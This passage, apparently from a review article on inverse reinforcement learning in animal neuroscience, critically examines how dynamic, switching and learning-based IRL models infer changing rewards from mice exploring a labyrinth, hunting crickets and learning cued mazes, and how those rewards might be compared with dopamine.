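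Selecting similar runs can also make home seem to grow more attractive. Suppose a mouse has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the maze every second, however long it has been inside, and a researcher keeps only the visits that lasted 15 to 20 seconds. Because every exit in those visits falls between seconds 15 and 20, a model fitted to them would show home suddenly becoming attractive, although the chance of leaving never changed. Rosenberg and colleagues found that real mice also left at an almost constant rate across all visits, apart from a slight excess of early exits among thirsty mice and some very short visits by the others. If fatigue had built up within a visit, the rate should have risen.

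To make the selected runs equally long, Ashwood and colleagues truncated the longest quarter and padded the shorter ones as if the mouse had stayed at home. They say that the padding added little to the data, but it did add evidence for a high reward at home late in the run. Real mice were most likely to re-enter the maze soon after returning to the cage, and their rate of entry fell by a factor of four over the first minute. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that mice went home because they were tired.

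### Time, place and direction

Even without these problems, the effects of time and place would be hard to separate in the selected runs. At second 3 nearly every thirsty mouse was on its way to the port, so the data contain almost nothing about how a mouse elsewhere in the maze would have behaved then. The model fills that gap by assuming that the maps stay the same and the weights change smoothly.

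Direction of travel is also tied to time. A mouse heading to the port and a mouse returning from it may stand at the same junction, but they have come from different nodes. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a mouse's recent path helps a great deal in predicting its next turn. If an exploring mouse chose equally among the three ways out of a junction, the uncertainty about its next move would be 1.59 bits. A model that used the current node and about three earlier ones reduced this to 1.24 bits. Dynamic IRL uses only the node and the time, and Ke and colleagues list this lack of history among the shortcomings of earlier models with changing rewards.

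A mouse that had learned a fixed sequence of turns to the port and back would also produce runs in which time, place and direction are correlated. Dynamic IRL would represent this habit as a declining interest in water and a growing interest in home. Better prediction of held-out data cannot rule out such a habit, because a table of turn frequencies for each node and second could predict the data equally well.

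### What the "explore" map may describe

Ashwood and colleagues present the explore map as a way to characterise exploration from behaviour alone, but its most distinctive feature is a high reward at a single node near home. Rosenberg and colleagues had noticed that mice with free access to water made an unusual number of visits of only 2 to 12 seconds, in which they ran to the central junction, turned round and ran back out. Several mice did this, often several times in a row. A high reward just inside the maze, followed by a growing reward at home, would describe these trips well.

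The selection method favours short trips like these. For this group of mice, two runs counted as similar if six or fewer changes would turn one into the other, so any two runs with six or fewer recorded positions were automatically similar. Long explorations through different parts of the maze were much less likely to match. The explore map may therefore reflect brief checks near the entrance more than the long searches that took up most of the mice's time in the maze.

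The smaller rewards elsewhere on the map need not reflect an attraction to those places either. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a walker with no preference for any place and no memory beyond its last move. It followed four turning probabilities measured from a real mouse, so it tended to keep going rather than reverse, alternate left and right turns, and take side branches. Mice with water in the cage visited dead ends near the edge of the maze 2.20 times as often as those near the centre, and the simulated walker's ratio was 1.97. Its turning rules accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in visits across dead ends. IRL with rewards attached to nodes would tend to assign reward to the popular dead ends, even though the walker only followed turning rules.

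A mouse may still find exploration rewarding, since it kept returning to a maze that gave it nothing. But a reward for seeing somewhere new would depend on where the mouse had recently been, and a fixed map of rewards across places can't represent that.

### Later fits to the same runs

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) used the published dynamic IRL code and the selected runs included with it. Adding maps improved dynamic IRL's predictions on held-out data only slightly for the thirsty mice and not at all for the others. This weakens the case for a separate explore map, which Ashwood and colleagues had based on two maps predicting held-out data better than one. A model whose reward switches between modes predicted both groups better than dynamic IRL did.

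Zhu and colleagues also simulated an agent that switched abruptly between two policies. A large σ would in principle let dynamic IRL follow such switches, but values from 0.01 to 10 made little difference once there were enough runs, and the method misjudged when the agent was likely to have given up on its goal. The shape of the curves fitted to mice is open to dispute. *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jha, Geadah and Pillow, 2024), two of whose authors had helped develop dynamic IRL, describes the rewards that dynamic IRL inferred as switching abruptly. It also calls the need to pool runs from several animals a main limitation, and it fits a switching model to each thirsty mouse separately.

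Later papers use drifting weights in other forms. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, use rewards that change gradually as mice learn. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, apply a random walk to the weights of "motifs", which are patterns of movement that can occur together, such as walking forward while sniffing. In films of freely moving mice, these weights predicted human observers' labels for the behaviour better than three other methods did. However, Wang, Ke and colleagues inferred rewards from the labyrinth runs, not from the films. They divided these runs into water seeking, home seeking and exploration before inferring the rewards, so the weights differed between segments but did not drift within them.

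### Comparing the weights with a brain

Ashwood and colleagues proposed a comparison with neural activity but could not carry it out because they had no neural recordings. Such a comparison should use the rewards, not the weights of the maps, because different maps and weights can produce the same rewards. Let w and h be the water and home maps, with weights a and b. The maps (w + h)/√2 and (w − h)/√2, with weights (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 respectively, give the same rewards and so fit the behaviour equally well. They also incur the same penalties, because the researchers used one σ for all the weights and one penalty strength for all the maps.

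If a falls by as much as b rises, the first new weight stays constant and the second falls √2 times as fast as a. A neuron could therefore track a weight in one description but none in the other, even though the data support both equally. The zero point of the rewards is also arbitrary at every second, so only differences between nodes, such as water minus home, can be meaningfully compared with a neural signal.

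That difference also changes steadily as the mouse runs to the port and back, as do the mouse's position and direction of travel. Visits where the mouse took an unusual route or found the port empty would therefore be the most informative for a comparison. The choice of brain region also matters. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) found that mutant mice lacking both structures could still learn a complex route through a different labyrinth within hours. So even if recordings from the neocortex or hippocampus failed to match the inferred rewards, the mouse might compute values elsewhere in the brain.

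## Rewards that switch and depend on the recent past

Dynamic IRL describes a thirsty mouse whose interest in water fades gradually from second to second. Switching models instead assume that the mouse jumps between a few modes, such as seeking water or going home, each with its own fixed reward function. Ashwood, Pillow and others had themselves found such jumps in a simpler setting, where mice making perceptual decisions alternated between discrete strategies. Papers on switching models cite that finding as a reason to expect jumps in the labyrinth too.

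The simplest switching model adds little more to ordinary IRL than a table of the probabilities of moving from each mode to each other mode in one step. These probabilities depend only on the current mode. Within a mode, the animal chooses its actions probabilistically, favouring those that lead to more of that mode's reward.

### Finding the modes and the rewards together

The experimenter can observe neither the modes nor the rewards, but could estimate either from the other. Expectation-maximisation starts with a guess at the rewards, then alternates between using the rewards to sort the steps into modes and fitting each mode's reward to its steps in the usual way.

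Suppose a mouse in a corridor takes four steps towards a water port and then four towards home. A first guess is that it moves towards the port on 70 per cent of steps in a water mode and on 30 per cent in a home mode. It is equally likely to start in either mode and has a 10 per cent chance of changing mode between steps.

Each round begins by inferring the modes. A step towards the port, taken alone, has a 70 per cent probability of belonging to the water mode. But modes tend to last, so the steps before and after it are also informative, and the forward–backward algorithm combines all this evidence. For the four steps towards the port, the probability of the water mode is then 84, 85, 81 and 67 per cent. For the four steps towards home, it is 33, 19, 15 and 16 per cent. The probability is lower for the fourth step towards the port than for the first three because a step towards home follows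 it.

The computer then refits the reward of each mode k by maximising

Σ w_k,t log π_k(a_t|s_t)

where w_k,t is the probability that step t belongs to mode k, and π_k is the policy that follows from that mode's reward. Every step thus counts towards both modes, in proportion to these probabilities. In the water mode, the steps towards the port have a total weight of 3.17 and the steps towards home 0.83, so the estimated share of steps towards the port rises from 70 to 79 per cent. If the mouse looks only one step ahead, the extra reward for moving towards the port rises from 0.85 to 1.34. A second round raises these figures to 90 per cent and 2.21. This record is so tidy that further rounds would push the share towards 100 per cent, but a longer record with occasional steps the wrong way would stop it lower. A full fit also re-estimates the chance of changing mode in each round.

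The method can separate the two modes only because they tend to persist from one step to the next. If the model drew a new mode at random for every step, any two equally likely modes that average 50 per cent would fit the data equally well, so the estimate would stay at 70 per cent.

Expectation-maximisation never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can converge on a poor solution, so researchers run it from several random starting points. For the labyrinth data, Zhu and colleagues used ten starting points and kept the solution that scored best on the test runs, so its score on those runs is somewhat optimistic.

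### A reward for every turn

Zhu and colleagues' model, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), refits the rewards in an unusually direct way. It gives every action at every node its own reward. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, with no entropy bonus. The agent still chooses softly, so for any two actions a and b at node s,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

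The solver counts how often the mouse took each action at each node while in a given mode. It uses these frequencies to calculate the differences between action values. It then accounts for the discounted value of what each action leads to and solves a set of linear equations to find the differences between rewards. It repeats the calculation until the rewards and values agree.

The equations leave one constant free at each node, and the smallest solution makes the rewards there sum to zero. At the last junction of the toy maze, where the mouse turns left towards water on 80 per cent of runs, the left turn gets a reward of 0.69 and the right turn −0.69. At the junction before it, where the mouse takes the onward turn 81 per cent of the time, that turn gets 0.41 and the alternative −0.41. In the original example, the onward turn had no reward of its own. Like the log-policy reward, these rewards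 can fit any turn frequencies except zero and one.

Zhu and colleagues chose the number of modes for the selected labyrinth runs with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances a model's fit against its number of parameters. Two modes scored best for each group of mice. The thirsty mice had a "thirsty" mode, in which the policy was to take the shortest path to the port, and a "tired" mode, in which it was to return to the entrance and stay there. They switched from thirsty to tired more readily than back. The label "tired" is open to the same doubts as dynamic IRL's home map, because both analyses used the same runs with the same padding at their ends.

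The mice with free access to water had a "tired" mode and an "exploring" mode. At each step, the exploring mode was more likely to end than to continue, so it lasted less than two steps on average, which is very short for a motive. This is also hard to reconcile with the way HIQL calculates values, because the agent plans as if its current mode will last forever. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhu and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps ahead still counts for 37 per cent of its full value, so the modelled mouse plans far beyond the point at which its goal is likely to change.

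### Choosing between two spouts

Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to nine thirsty mice in a reversal task, in which only one of two spouts gave water. The correct spout changed once a mouse had chosen correctly on 75 per cent of the last 15 trials and at least 20 trials had passed. The data covered 64 sessions of about 87 trials each. The state was the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes, because that length of history predicted held-out data best.

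Either two or three modes were acceptable under the BIC, and the researchers used three because they found that number easier to interpret biologically. Overall, the mice chose correctly on 74 per cent of trials.

| Mode | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Repeats a rewarded choice but chooses at random after an error | 64% |
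| Exploration | Switches sides whatever the outcome | 56% |

The differences in accuracy follow largely from the policies. A mouse that always repeated rewarded choices and switched after errors would choose wrongly only on the first trial after each reversal, and one that always switched sides would be right about half the time. The differences are therefore weak evidence that the modes correspond to distinct states of the animal.

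The exploration mode appeared mainly right after a reversal and lasted only a few trials. It was more likely to appear then if the mouse had probably been in the exploitation mode before the reversal. Zhu and colleagues conclude that mice explore deliberately when they are engaged and understand the task. But mice are expected to switch after an error in both modes, so the first trials after a reversal give little evidence about which mode a mouse is in.

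In the exploration mode, the inferred reward is for changing sides rather than for getting water. A rule such as "switch sides" would describe the same choices without any reward. Calling the inferred value a reward would be more justified if it also predicted what the mice did when the experimenter changed the task.

### Where the mouse is and where it has been

In HIQL, a mouse is as likely to lose interest in water one step before the port as just after drinking. Ke and colleagues addressed this in SWIRL ("switching IRL") by making the chance of changing mode depend on the mouse's location. They also made the reward at a node depend on the previous node, so reaching the water port can be rewarding while staying there is not. This suits the labyrinth's port, which stays empty for a while after each drop.

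They fitted SWIRL to the thirsty mice's recordings, divided into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, without restricting the data to similar runs. The fit they present has three modes: water, home and explore. In the water mode, reaching the port had a high reward wherever the mouse came from. In the explore mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for arriving at the port, 1.0 for leaving it and 0.4 for staying.

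In one held-out example, visits to the port consistently came near the end of water segments, and visits to the maze entrance typically came at the end of home segments, although the researchers had not given the model either location. Simpler versions of SWIRL switched more rapidly and produced water segments without a visit to the port. This is good evidence that the full model divides the recordings at meaningful points. However, its state does not include whether the mouse received water, so it cannot distinguish whether a mouse left because it had drunk or because the port was empty.

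The reward's dependence on the previous node adds less memory than it seems to. In a maze with fixed walls, the mouse gets from node x to node y by taking a particular turn at x, so a reward for visiting the two nodes in succession is a reward for that turn. Once the mouse is at y, its next move can't change that reward, so the soft-optimal policy within each mode still depends only on the current node. Ke and colleagues found that two-node rewards improved held-out prediction, but one would expect this improvement from replacing rewards for places with more flexible rewards for turns.

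Rewards that depend on three or four successive nodes make the mouse's choices depend on its route, and they predicted held-out behaviour even better. Ke and colleagues suggest that the mice did not know the whole maze and relied on their recent path. But the turning habits that Rosenberg and colleagues had found in these recordings could also produce this improvement.

Adding more nodes to the history soon becomes impractical. Two-node histories already give 16,129 combinations in this maze, although the walls rule out most of them. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, instead used a recurrent neural network, which summarises the trajectory so far and converts that summary into a probability for each mode at every step. Their model, PRISM, uses the HIQL solver to find the rewards. They tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely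 to change goal with every barrier it hit. In an example trajectory, the inferred modes followed the hidden count of barriers hit.

On the 238 labyrinth trajectories, PRISM with three modes scored −0.65 per decision and SWIRL scored −0.73. If these are natural logarithms, PRISM typically assigned a probability of 52 per cent to the action the mouse took, and SWIRL 48 per cent.

The comparison may favour PRISM because, unlike SWIRL, its network receives the current action before assigning the mode that is used to predict that action. In an extreme case, the network could select a "left" mode whenever its input contained a left turn and a "right" mode whenever it contained a right turn, and the model would score perfectly without predicting anything. Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes of mode in the labyrinth fit, which discourages this, but part of the 0.08 difference could still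 come from the network's access to the action.

### How many modes does a mouse have?

Jha and colleagues' 2024 model, discrete dynamical IRL, attaches rewards only to places. It favours modes that last and similar rewards at neighbouring nodes. The researchers fitted the model to individual mice, using an average of about 15,000 moves from each, sampled once a second. They left out the first 20 minutes, when the mice were still learning the maze.

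All ten mice had a water-seeking mode and spent about 30 to 40 per cent of the time in it. The other two modes described exploration, and their maps differed between mice. Five mice used all three modes about equally, while the other five used one of the exploration modes only occasionally. In one example mouse, the chance of staying in a mode for another second was between 93 and 95 per cent, so modes lasted roughly 14 to 20 seconds on average. Some of this persistence may come from the model's bias towards lasting modes.

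Jha et al. and Ke et al. both report three modes, but not the same three. One study found water seeking and two kinds of exploration, and the other found water seeking, going home and one kind of exploration. They also chose the number of modes for different reasons.

| Study | Modes reported for thirsty mice | How the number was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 | Lowest BIC |
| Jha and colleagues | 3 | Held-out score levelled off at about 3 |
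| Ke and colleagues | 3 | Score levelled off beyond 4, but the fourth mode mainly split exploration into two similar maps |
| Sheng and colleagues | 3 | Two obvious goals plus exploration, a reported plateau from 4, and comparison with SWIRL |

The plateau is hard to see in Sheng and colleagues' held-out scores, which were −0.87, −0.76, −0.65, −0.59, −0.55 and −0.52 for one to six modes. The scores were still improving at six modes, though by smaller amounts, so choosing the number of modes by held-out score alone would have given more than three.

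A model can score better with more modes even if the mouse does not have more motives. In Jha and colleagues' simulation, the held-out score peaked at the true number of modes, two, but the simulated agent behaved exactly as the model assumed. With a real mouse, an extra mode can make up for errors elsewhere in the model. Suppose a mouse habitually alternates left and right turns. A model with no memory of past turns could represent this as one mode that rewards left turns and another that rewards right turns, with a switch at every junction. The second mode would greatly improve prediction even though the mouse's motives never changed.

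### Sudden steps or gradual drift?

HIQL predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes in reward describe natural decisions better than smooth drift does. However, the two models differ in more than switching. In the simulated gridworld, HIQL predicted behaviour better even when each model had a single fixed reward, so switching could not explain that advantage. The researchers attribute it to HIQL's solver, which calculates rewards directly and so avoids approximation errors. Another likely reason is that HIQL assigns rewards to actions, while dynamic IRL assigns them to places. The simulated agent switched between two policies, and rewards for actions can match the average of two policies even when no reward for places can.

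In the labyrinth, HIQL had a consistently better BIC than dynamic IRL only when the models had more than one mode or map. Additional modes seem to have helped with the real mice, but perhaps not because the mice's motives changed in steps. Dynamic IRL shares its weights across runs, whereas HIQL infers the modes of each run separately and can use a mouse's earlier moves to predict its later ones. A mouse heading inwards will probably keep heading inwards, so the mode may partly represent direction of travel. A fairer test would give both models the same kind of reward and let the drifting weights differ between runs.

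Neither kind of fit can show by itself whether the change is gradual or sudden. A model with two modes would represent even a gradual loss of interest in water as a switch at an uncertain time. HIQL's thirsty mode appears to fade gradually when averaged over all runs, even though the model assumes sudden switches.

The two accounts predict different behaviour around the time of the change. Suppose a mouse in the corridor moves towards its current goal on 90 per cent of steps. If mice switch suddenly, at the midpoint half of them are still heading for the port and half are heading home. Three successive steps by the same mouse, with no switch between them, will all be in the same direction 73 per cent of the time. If the two goals instead become equally attractive to every mouse, each step is equally likely to go either way, and all three will agree only 25 per cent of the time. A mouse whose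 goals change gradually should therefore go back and forth more before it turns for home. The overall scores in the labyrinth studies do not isolate this difference.

Wang and colleagues reject discrete switching as a general description of behaviour and propose a changing mixture of motifs instead. Their labyrinth fit does not test this proposal, because they took its three modes from SWIRL. Most of the motifs they found in the labyrinth each contributed mainly to one mode, which fits separate goals at least as well as it fits mixtures.

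They also compared reward maps from different methods. Dynamic IRL used its own selected runs and did not divide behaviour into modes, but its maps correlated strongly with SWIRL's, and more closely than Wang and colleagues' own maps did. The drift and switching models therefore give broadly similar estimates of which places attracted the mice, though they differ in how they describe changes in that attraction.

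Wang and colleagues tested whether their mixtures for films of freely moving mice were merely smoothed switches between discrete states. If so, mixing should be concentrated around changes of behaviour. They used 200 clips of 200 frames each, which human observers had labelled with six behaviours. On a scale from 0 to 1, mixing was 0.79 both near changes and within stable behaviour. Smoothed versions of the human labels scored 0.26 near changes and 0.01 elsewhere.

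This measure does not show that several behaviours were mixed, because a single discrete behaviour could also have a fixed pattern of weights spread over many motifs. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how well the weights predict the human labels. The continuous weights gave 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 62 per cent when the researchers replaced them with 64 discrete states and smoothed the transitions. Always guessing the most common label gave 56 per cent. But the researchers split individual frames at random between training and testing, so the training set often included frames a thirtieth of a second away from a test frame. The continuous weights change little between such frames, which probably inflated their accuracy.

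Even a clean result would be evidence about movement more than about goals. A mouse could change its goal abruptly while its body moved smoothly from one posture to the next. It could also switch between goals within a trial, and the goals themselves could change over days of learning. Jha and colleagues' 2026 framework can infer objectives that switch and ones that change gradually with experience.

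### Better predictions and truer rewards

In simulations, where researchers know the true reward, the model that best predicts behaviour does not always best recover an agent's aims. In Zhu and colleagues' gridworld, the agent had one policy for reaching a distant goal and another for giving up and returning to the start. They measured each inferred policy's error as the difference between its value and the real policy's value, both calculated with the true reward. HIQL predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL, but its error for the goal policy was 5.58, compared with 2.97 for dynamic IRL at its best setting. Dynamic IRL did poorly on the policy for giving up.

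Sheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their simulation with barriers. PRISM had the best held-out score, but a model with a single fixed reward had a smaller error for the goal policy (2.06 compared with PRISM's 2.40). PRISM had the smaller error for the policy of giving up (5.60 compared with 6.74). These errors compare only the policies, and a wrong reward can produce the right policy, so a small error doesn't mean that the inferred reward is correct.

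Ke and colleagues compared recovered rewards with the true ones in a simulated gridworld where water was available only once per visit. Only the full version of SWIRL recovered the rewards accurately, and it also predicted held-out data best. But the simulated agent had the kind of reward and switching that SWIRL assumes, and mice may not.

With the real mice, rewards for turns have the identifiability problem in every mode, even if the experimenter knows exactly when the mouse is in each one. HIQL and PRISM rely on the solver's rule to choose among the possible solutions. Discrete dynamical IRL is more restrictive because it assigns rewards to places, so some patterns of turning could be evidence against it. This restriction could make its predictions worse even if its rewards were closer to what the mice wanted.

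Ke and colleagues directly tested whether rewards improve a switching IRL model by comparing SWIRL with two models that have modes but no rewards. They used recordings of mice in an empty arena, which they also used to compare inferred rewards with dopamine. The states were nine common syllables, and each action was the choice of the next syllable. All four versions of SWIRL predicted held-out sequences better than the reward-free models, which learned the probability of each next syllable in each mode. They take this as evidence that learning rewards helps to explain behaviour.

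In this experiment, SWIRL had a separate reward for each pair of current and next syllables. The log-policy reward can turn any table of nonzero probabilities into rewards of that kind, so the simplest version of SWIRL and its reward-free counterpart can make exactly the same predictions if they have the same switching rules. Any difference in their scores must therefore come from the fitting, such as where it started or when it stopped, and is not evidence that the mice were pursuing rewards.

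## Changing objectives in mice that hunt crickets or learn a cued maze

In their 2024 switching model of the labyrinth, Jha and colleagues left out the period when the mice were learning the maze. They suggested that later work might trace differences in how the mice explored back to that period. Their 2026 framework includes learning, and they use it to infer both objectives that switch over time and objectives that change gradually with experience. They applied it to mice capturing crickets and to mice learning a cued labyrinth.

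### One framework for two timescales

In both cases an objective is an internal reward function, and the framework infers the rewards together with the policies that follow from them. The function r_k,n(s), the reward of state s in mode k after n sessions of experience, can describe both kinds of change. During a hunt, k switches between values while n stays the same. As a mouse learns a maze, n increases and the reward map changes.

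Real hunting probably involves both. According to *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research*, laboratory mice attack crickets even if they have never seen one, but they become faster over several days of practice. If a researcher pooled data from those days and fitted a model that allowed only switching, the model might assign clumsy early hunts to one mode and skilled later hunts to another, even if the mouse wanted the cricket equally throughout. A mode that appeared only in the first few days could be a sign of this error.

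A hunt is also harder than a labyrinth to divide into states and actions, because the cricket's position relative to the mouse matters and changes continuously. Wang and colleagues point out that dynamic IRL, the method with drifting weights, calculates values in a table with one entry per state, so it cannot handle continuous movement. One remedy is to divide the distance to the cricket into ten ranges and its direction into twelve, which gives 120 states. Adding five ranges for the cricket's speed makes 600. Leaving speed out keeps the number of states down, but the model then cannot represent a mouse that waits for the cricket to stop before pouncing, and it may fit the waiting as a separate objective.

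Researchers must make a similar choice about the actions. *Characterizing Goal-driven Dynamics Underlying Naturalistic Behavior*, a 2025 Stanford description of a related project led by Jha, proposes a model in which the animal's goals and surroundings influence which syllable comes next. Syllables are short, recurring units of movement that software finds in video.

The 2024 model, like most such fits, assumed that the mouse knew the transition probabilities. In a maze, these follow from the floor plan. In a hunt, they depend partly on how the cricket moves, which a researcher would have to estimate from the recordings and which a mouse meeting its first cricket probably doesn't know.

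### Objectives during a hunt

In the early 1970s the comparative psychologist Karla Thomas Butler exposed seven strains of laboratory mice to crickets, and mice of every strain killed them. Such a task is attractive for IRL because the mouse pursues the goal without being trained to.

Jha and colleagues identified a small set of objectives that the mice switched between during a trial. A change in behaviour does not by itself show that a mouse's objective has changed. For example, a soft-optimal mouse rewarded only for catching the cricket would turn when the cricket is to one side, run when it is far ahead and grab when it is within reach. A single reward can therefore produce behaviour that appears to have three stages.

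Better evidence for a switch comes from moments when the mouse behaves differently in the same state. Suppose the cricket is 5 cm ahead, and the mouse sometimes lunges and sometimes walks away. Under a model with one reward, this difference must be random. The model draws each action independently given the state, so the mouse should soon turn back. If it stays away for several seconds, a separate mode explains the behaviour better. The mode could still reflect a variable missing from the state, such as whether the cricket has just jumped.

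An experimenter could investigate this with the robotic crickets that *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* proposes, because they allow control over features of the prey such as its posture. Presenting the same cricket in the same position during different inferred modes would show whether the mode predicts how the mouse responds.

### Generating whole stretches of behaviour

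For both the hunts and the labyrinth, the models predicted held-out actions and generated extended behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Generating behaviour is the harder test because mistakes accumulate. The model receives only a starting state, draws an action from its policy, computes the resulting state and continues from there. When a model only predicts the next action, the researcher supplies the animal's real situation before every prediction, so one mistake does not affect the next.

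Suppose a mouse has to make six correct turns to reach water and makes each one correctly 97 per cent of the time, while the model assigns each correct turn a probability of 90 per cent. The model scores only about 0.05 bits per decision worse than one with the correct probability, a difference that is easy to overlook. Yet the mouse completes 83 per cent of its trips without an error, compared with 53 per cent for a mouse simulated from the model.

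Generating behaviour also tests whether a model switches objectives at the right times. When a switching model predicts a real mouse, it can infer from the last few steps that the mouse has lost interest in the cricket and adjust its next prediction, but to generate a hunt it has to determine when the mouse loses interest. A model that switches at random moments might therefore predict well but generate mice that give up just as they catch up with the cricket.

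*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes the same kind of check for people, in which researchers train an artificial agent on the estimated reward and compare its behaviour with the people's. The check is harder for hunting because the prey reacts. If a simulated mouse chases a recorded cricket, the cricket will flee from where the real mouse was rather than from the simulated one. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics via reinforcement learning* deals with a similar problem in interacting flies and newts, and estimates how the animals move and learns what they choose to do.

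Some agreement between real and generated behaviour may be automatic. Rawat and Rust discuss Abbeel and Ng's result that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, matching an expert's expected discounted total of each feature is enough to imitate the expert. Maximum-entropy IRL matches such totals, so if the reward has a term for being at the water port, in the simplest case the simulated animal will spend about the right amount of time there, though perhaps at the wrong moments. Comparing features that the reward does not contain, such as the time between visits or the number of wrong turns on the way, is a more demanding test.

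A model can also generate realistic behaviour without inferring any reward. In *Probabilistic Models of Larval Zebrafish Behavior Reveal Structure on Many Scales*, Johnson, Linderman and colleagues (2020) predicted the movements of young zebrafish from their surroundings, recent behaviour and hunger. Their simulations reproduced patterns on several timescales. Generating realistic behaviour is therefore good evidence that a model has the right policy over long stretches, but it cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy.

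### A new reward, a better map or a new policy

Jha and colleagues inferred how the internal rewards of mice changed as the mice learned the cued labyrinth. A mouse's behaviour could change during learning because it wants something different, knows the maze better, has learned what the cue means, or has formed a habit of making certain turns.

These explanations can produce the same data at the last junction of the toy maze. Suppose that water on the left is always worth 1.39 to a mouse, but that the mouse does not at first know which arm holds it. It begins by turning left half the time. When it is 75 per cent sure of the left arm, the left turn is worth 1.04 on average and the right turn 0.35, so it turns left 67 per cent of the time. Once it is certain, it turns left 80 per cent of the time. A researcher who assumes that the mouse knew where the water was all along will infer a water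 reward that rises from 0 to 0.69 to 1.39, although the water's value to the mouse never changed. A direct policy learner could produce the same three percentages, and so could a mouse that knew the maze but became thirstier.

If a mouse's knowledge is incomplete, a model can also infer rewards where there are none. Before the last junction, the mouse reaches an earlier one, where one turn leads on towards the water and the other ends the run. The mouse knows the last junction well and turns left there 80 per cent of the time, but it has not learned that the onward turn leads to it, so it takes that turn only half the time. With γ at 0.9, a model that assumes full knowledge assigns a value of 1.45 to what lies beyond the onward turn, so it has to give the turn itself a reward of −1.45 to explain the mouse's indifference. This negative reward disappears once the mouse learns the connection.

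Shifting the reward maps can make such a change look even stranger. The 2024 study shifted each map so that its lowest reward was zero, because an added constant does not affect the policy in a continuing task. In the example, this shift raises the onward turn before learning from −1.45 to zero and water from 1.39 to 2.84. After learning, nothing has a negative reward, so water stays at 1.39. The reward for water seems to have halved, though neither the water nor the mouse's liking for it changed. Comparisons between sessions should use differences in reward between fixed places, but even those will be misleading if the model is wrong about what the mouse knew.

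There is some evidence that mice learn a new task by adjusting their policy directly. Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, analysed 31 mice that learned from scratch to turn a wheel to bring a striped pattern to the centre of a screen for sugar water. They typically trained for 22 days and over 12,000 trials. The probability of choosing each side depended on a set of weights for the stimulus, the previous choice and other influences. After each choice, the weights moved towards repeating it by an amount proportional to

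α (R − β)(1 − p)

where α is the learning rate, R the reward, β a baseline and p the probability the mouse had given to that choice. This kind of rule fitted significantly better than a standard model that learned the values of the two choices, which agrees with what Coddington and colleagues found for licking. The policy model also allowed a more flexible kind of random drift in its weights, however, and that may account for part of its advantage.

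Two of the details would cause trouble for IRL. Mice learned one side faster than the other, and which side came first varied between animals. A reward function fitted session by session could show correct choices on one side becoming rewarding well before correct choices on the other, although the sugar water was the same. The estimated baseline was also negative. With α at 0.1, p at one half, a reward of 1 and a baseline of −0.2, the update strengthens a rewarded choice by 0.06 and an unrewarded one by 0.01. An error therefore makes the same error slightly more likely, and Geadah and Pillow found that the mice did do worse after mistakes. The resulting bias might appear in IRL as a growing preference for the wrong side.

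Their approach could also improve models of changing rewards. They split each change in the weights into a part that the learning rule predicted from the mouse's choices and a remainder that they treated as noise. If researchers replaced dynamic IRL's random walk with competing rules for how experience changes a reward, a map or a policy, they could at least test which rule best predicts the next session.

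Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice learned the route to water after about ten successes, and that they gained knowledge of the labyrinth in sudden steps, which the researchers could date to within a few minutes. A lasting jump is easier to explain as a discovery than as a change in thirst. A model that only lets rewards change gradually would spread the jump over the surrounding period and make it look like slowly growing motivation.

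Held-out prediction and generated behaviour cannot show which explanation is right if all of them predict the same choices at every stage of training. Experimenters have to create situations in which the predictions differ. For instance, changing the start and the goal on every trial prevents a mouse from relying on one practised sequence of turns. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026), mice trained in this way strongly favoured the shortest path to a visually cued goal and showed knowledge of new mazes from their first sessions in them. If mice learn the layout of a cued labyrinth as quickly, changes in later sessions need another explanation. Letting mice explore a maze before it contains any reward would also help, because any later advantage in reaching the goal would be hard to attribute to rewarded practice.

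Another approach is to estimate knowledge and reward together. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) does this by maximum likelihood, taking the basic structure of the task as given. Joint estimation can work only if the experiment includes situations where a mistaken belief and an unusual preference would lead to different actions.

Jha and colleagues present their moment-by-moment estimates of an animal's objectives as a quantitative basis for studying how the brain organises natural behaviour. In mice that are still learning, correlating these estimates with neural activity would need careful controls, because a neural signal that grew over training would match a growing inferred reward whether it reflected how much the mouse wanted the goal, how sure it was of the way or how often it had practised the route. If the goal is water, devaluing it by letting a trained mouse drink its fill could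 separate the first explanation from the other two. A neural signal for the reward should fall on the first trial afterwards, whereas a signal for knowledge of the maze or the practised turns should not.

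## Inferred rewards compared with dopamine in freely moving mice

Two studies have compared rewards inferred by IRL with dopamine measured in the same animals. Both used the same set of recordings, made while mice wandered around an empty arena with no task.

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) put mice in a dark, featureless arena for 30 minutes at a time and filmed them with a depth camera. Software divided the films into syllables such as rears, turns and pauses. The mice commonly used 37 syllables, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. In 14 mice, the researchers also measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in sequencing movements.

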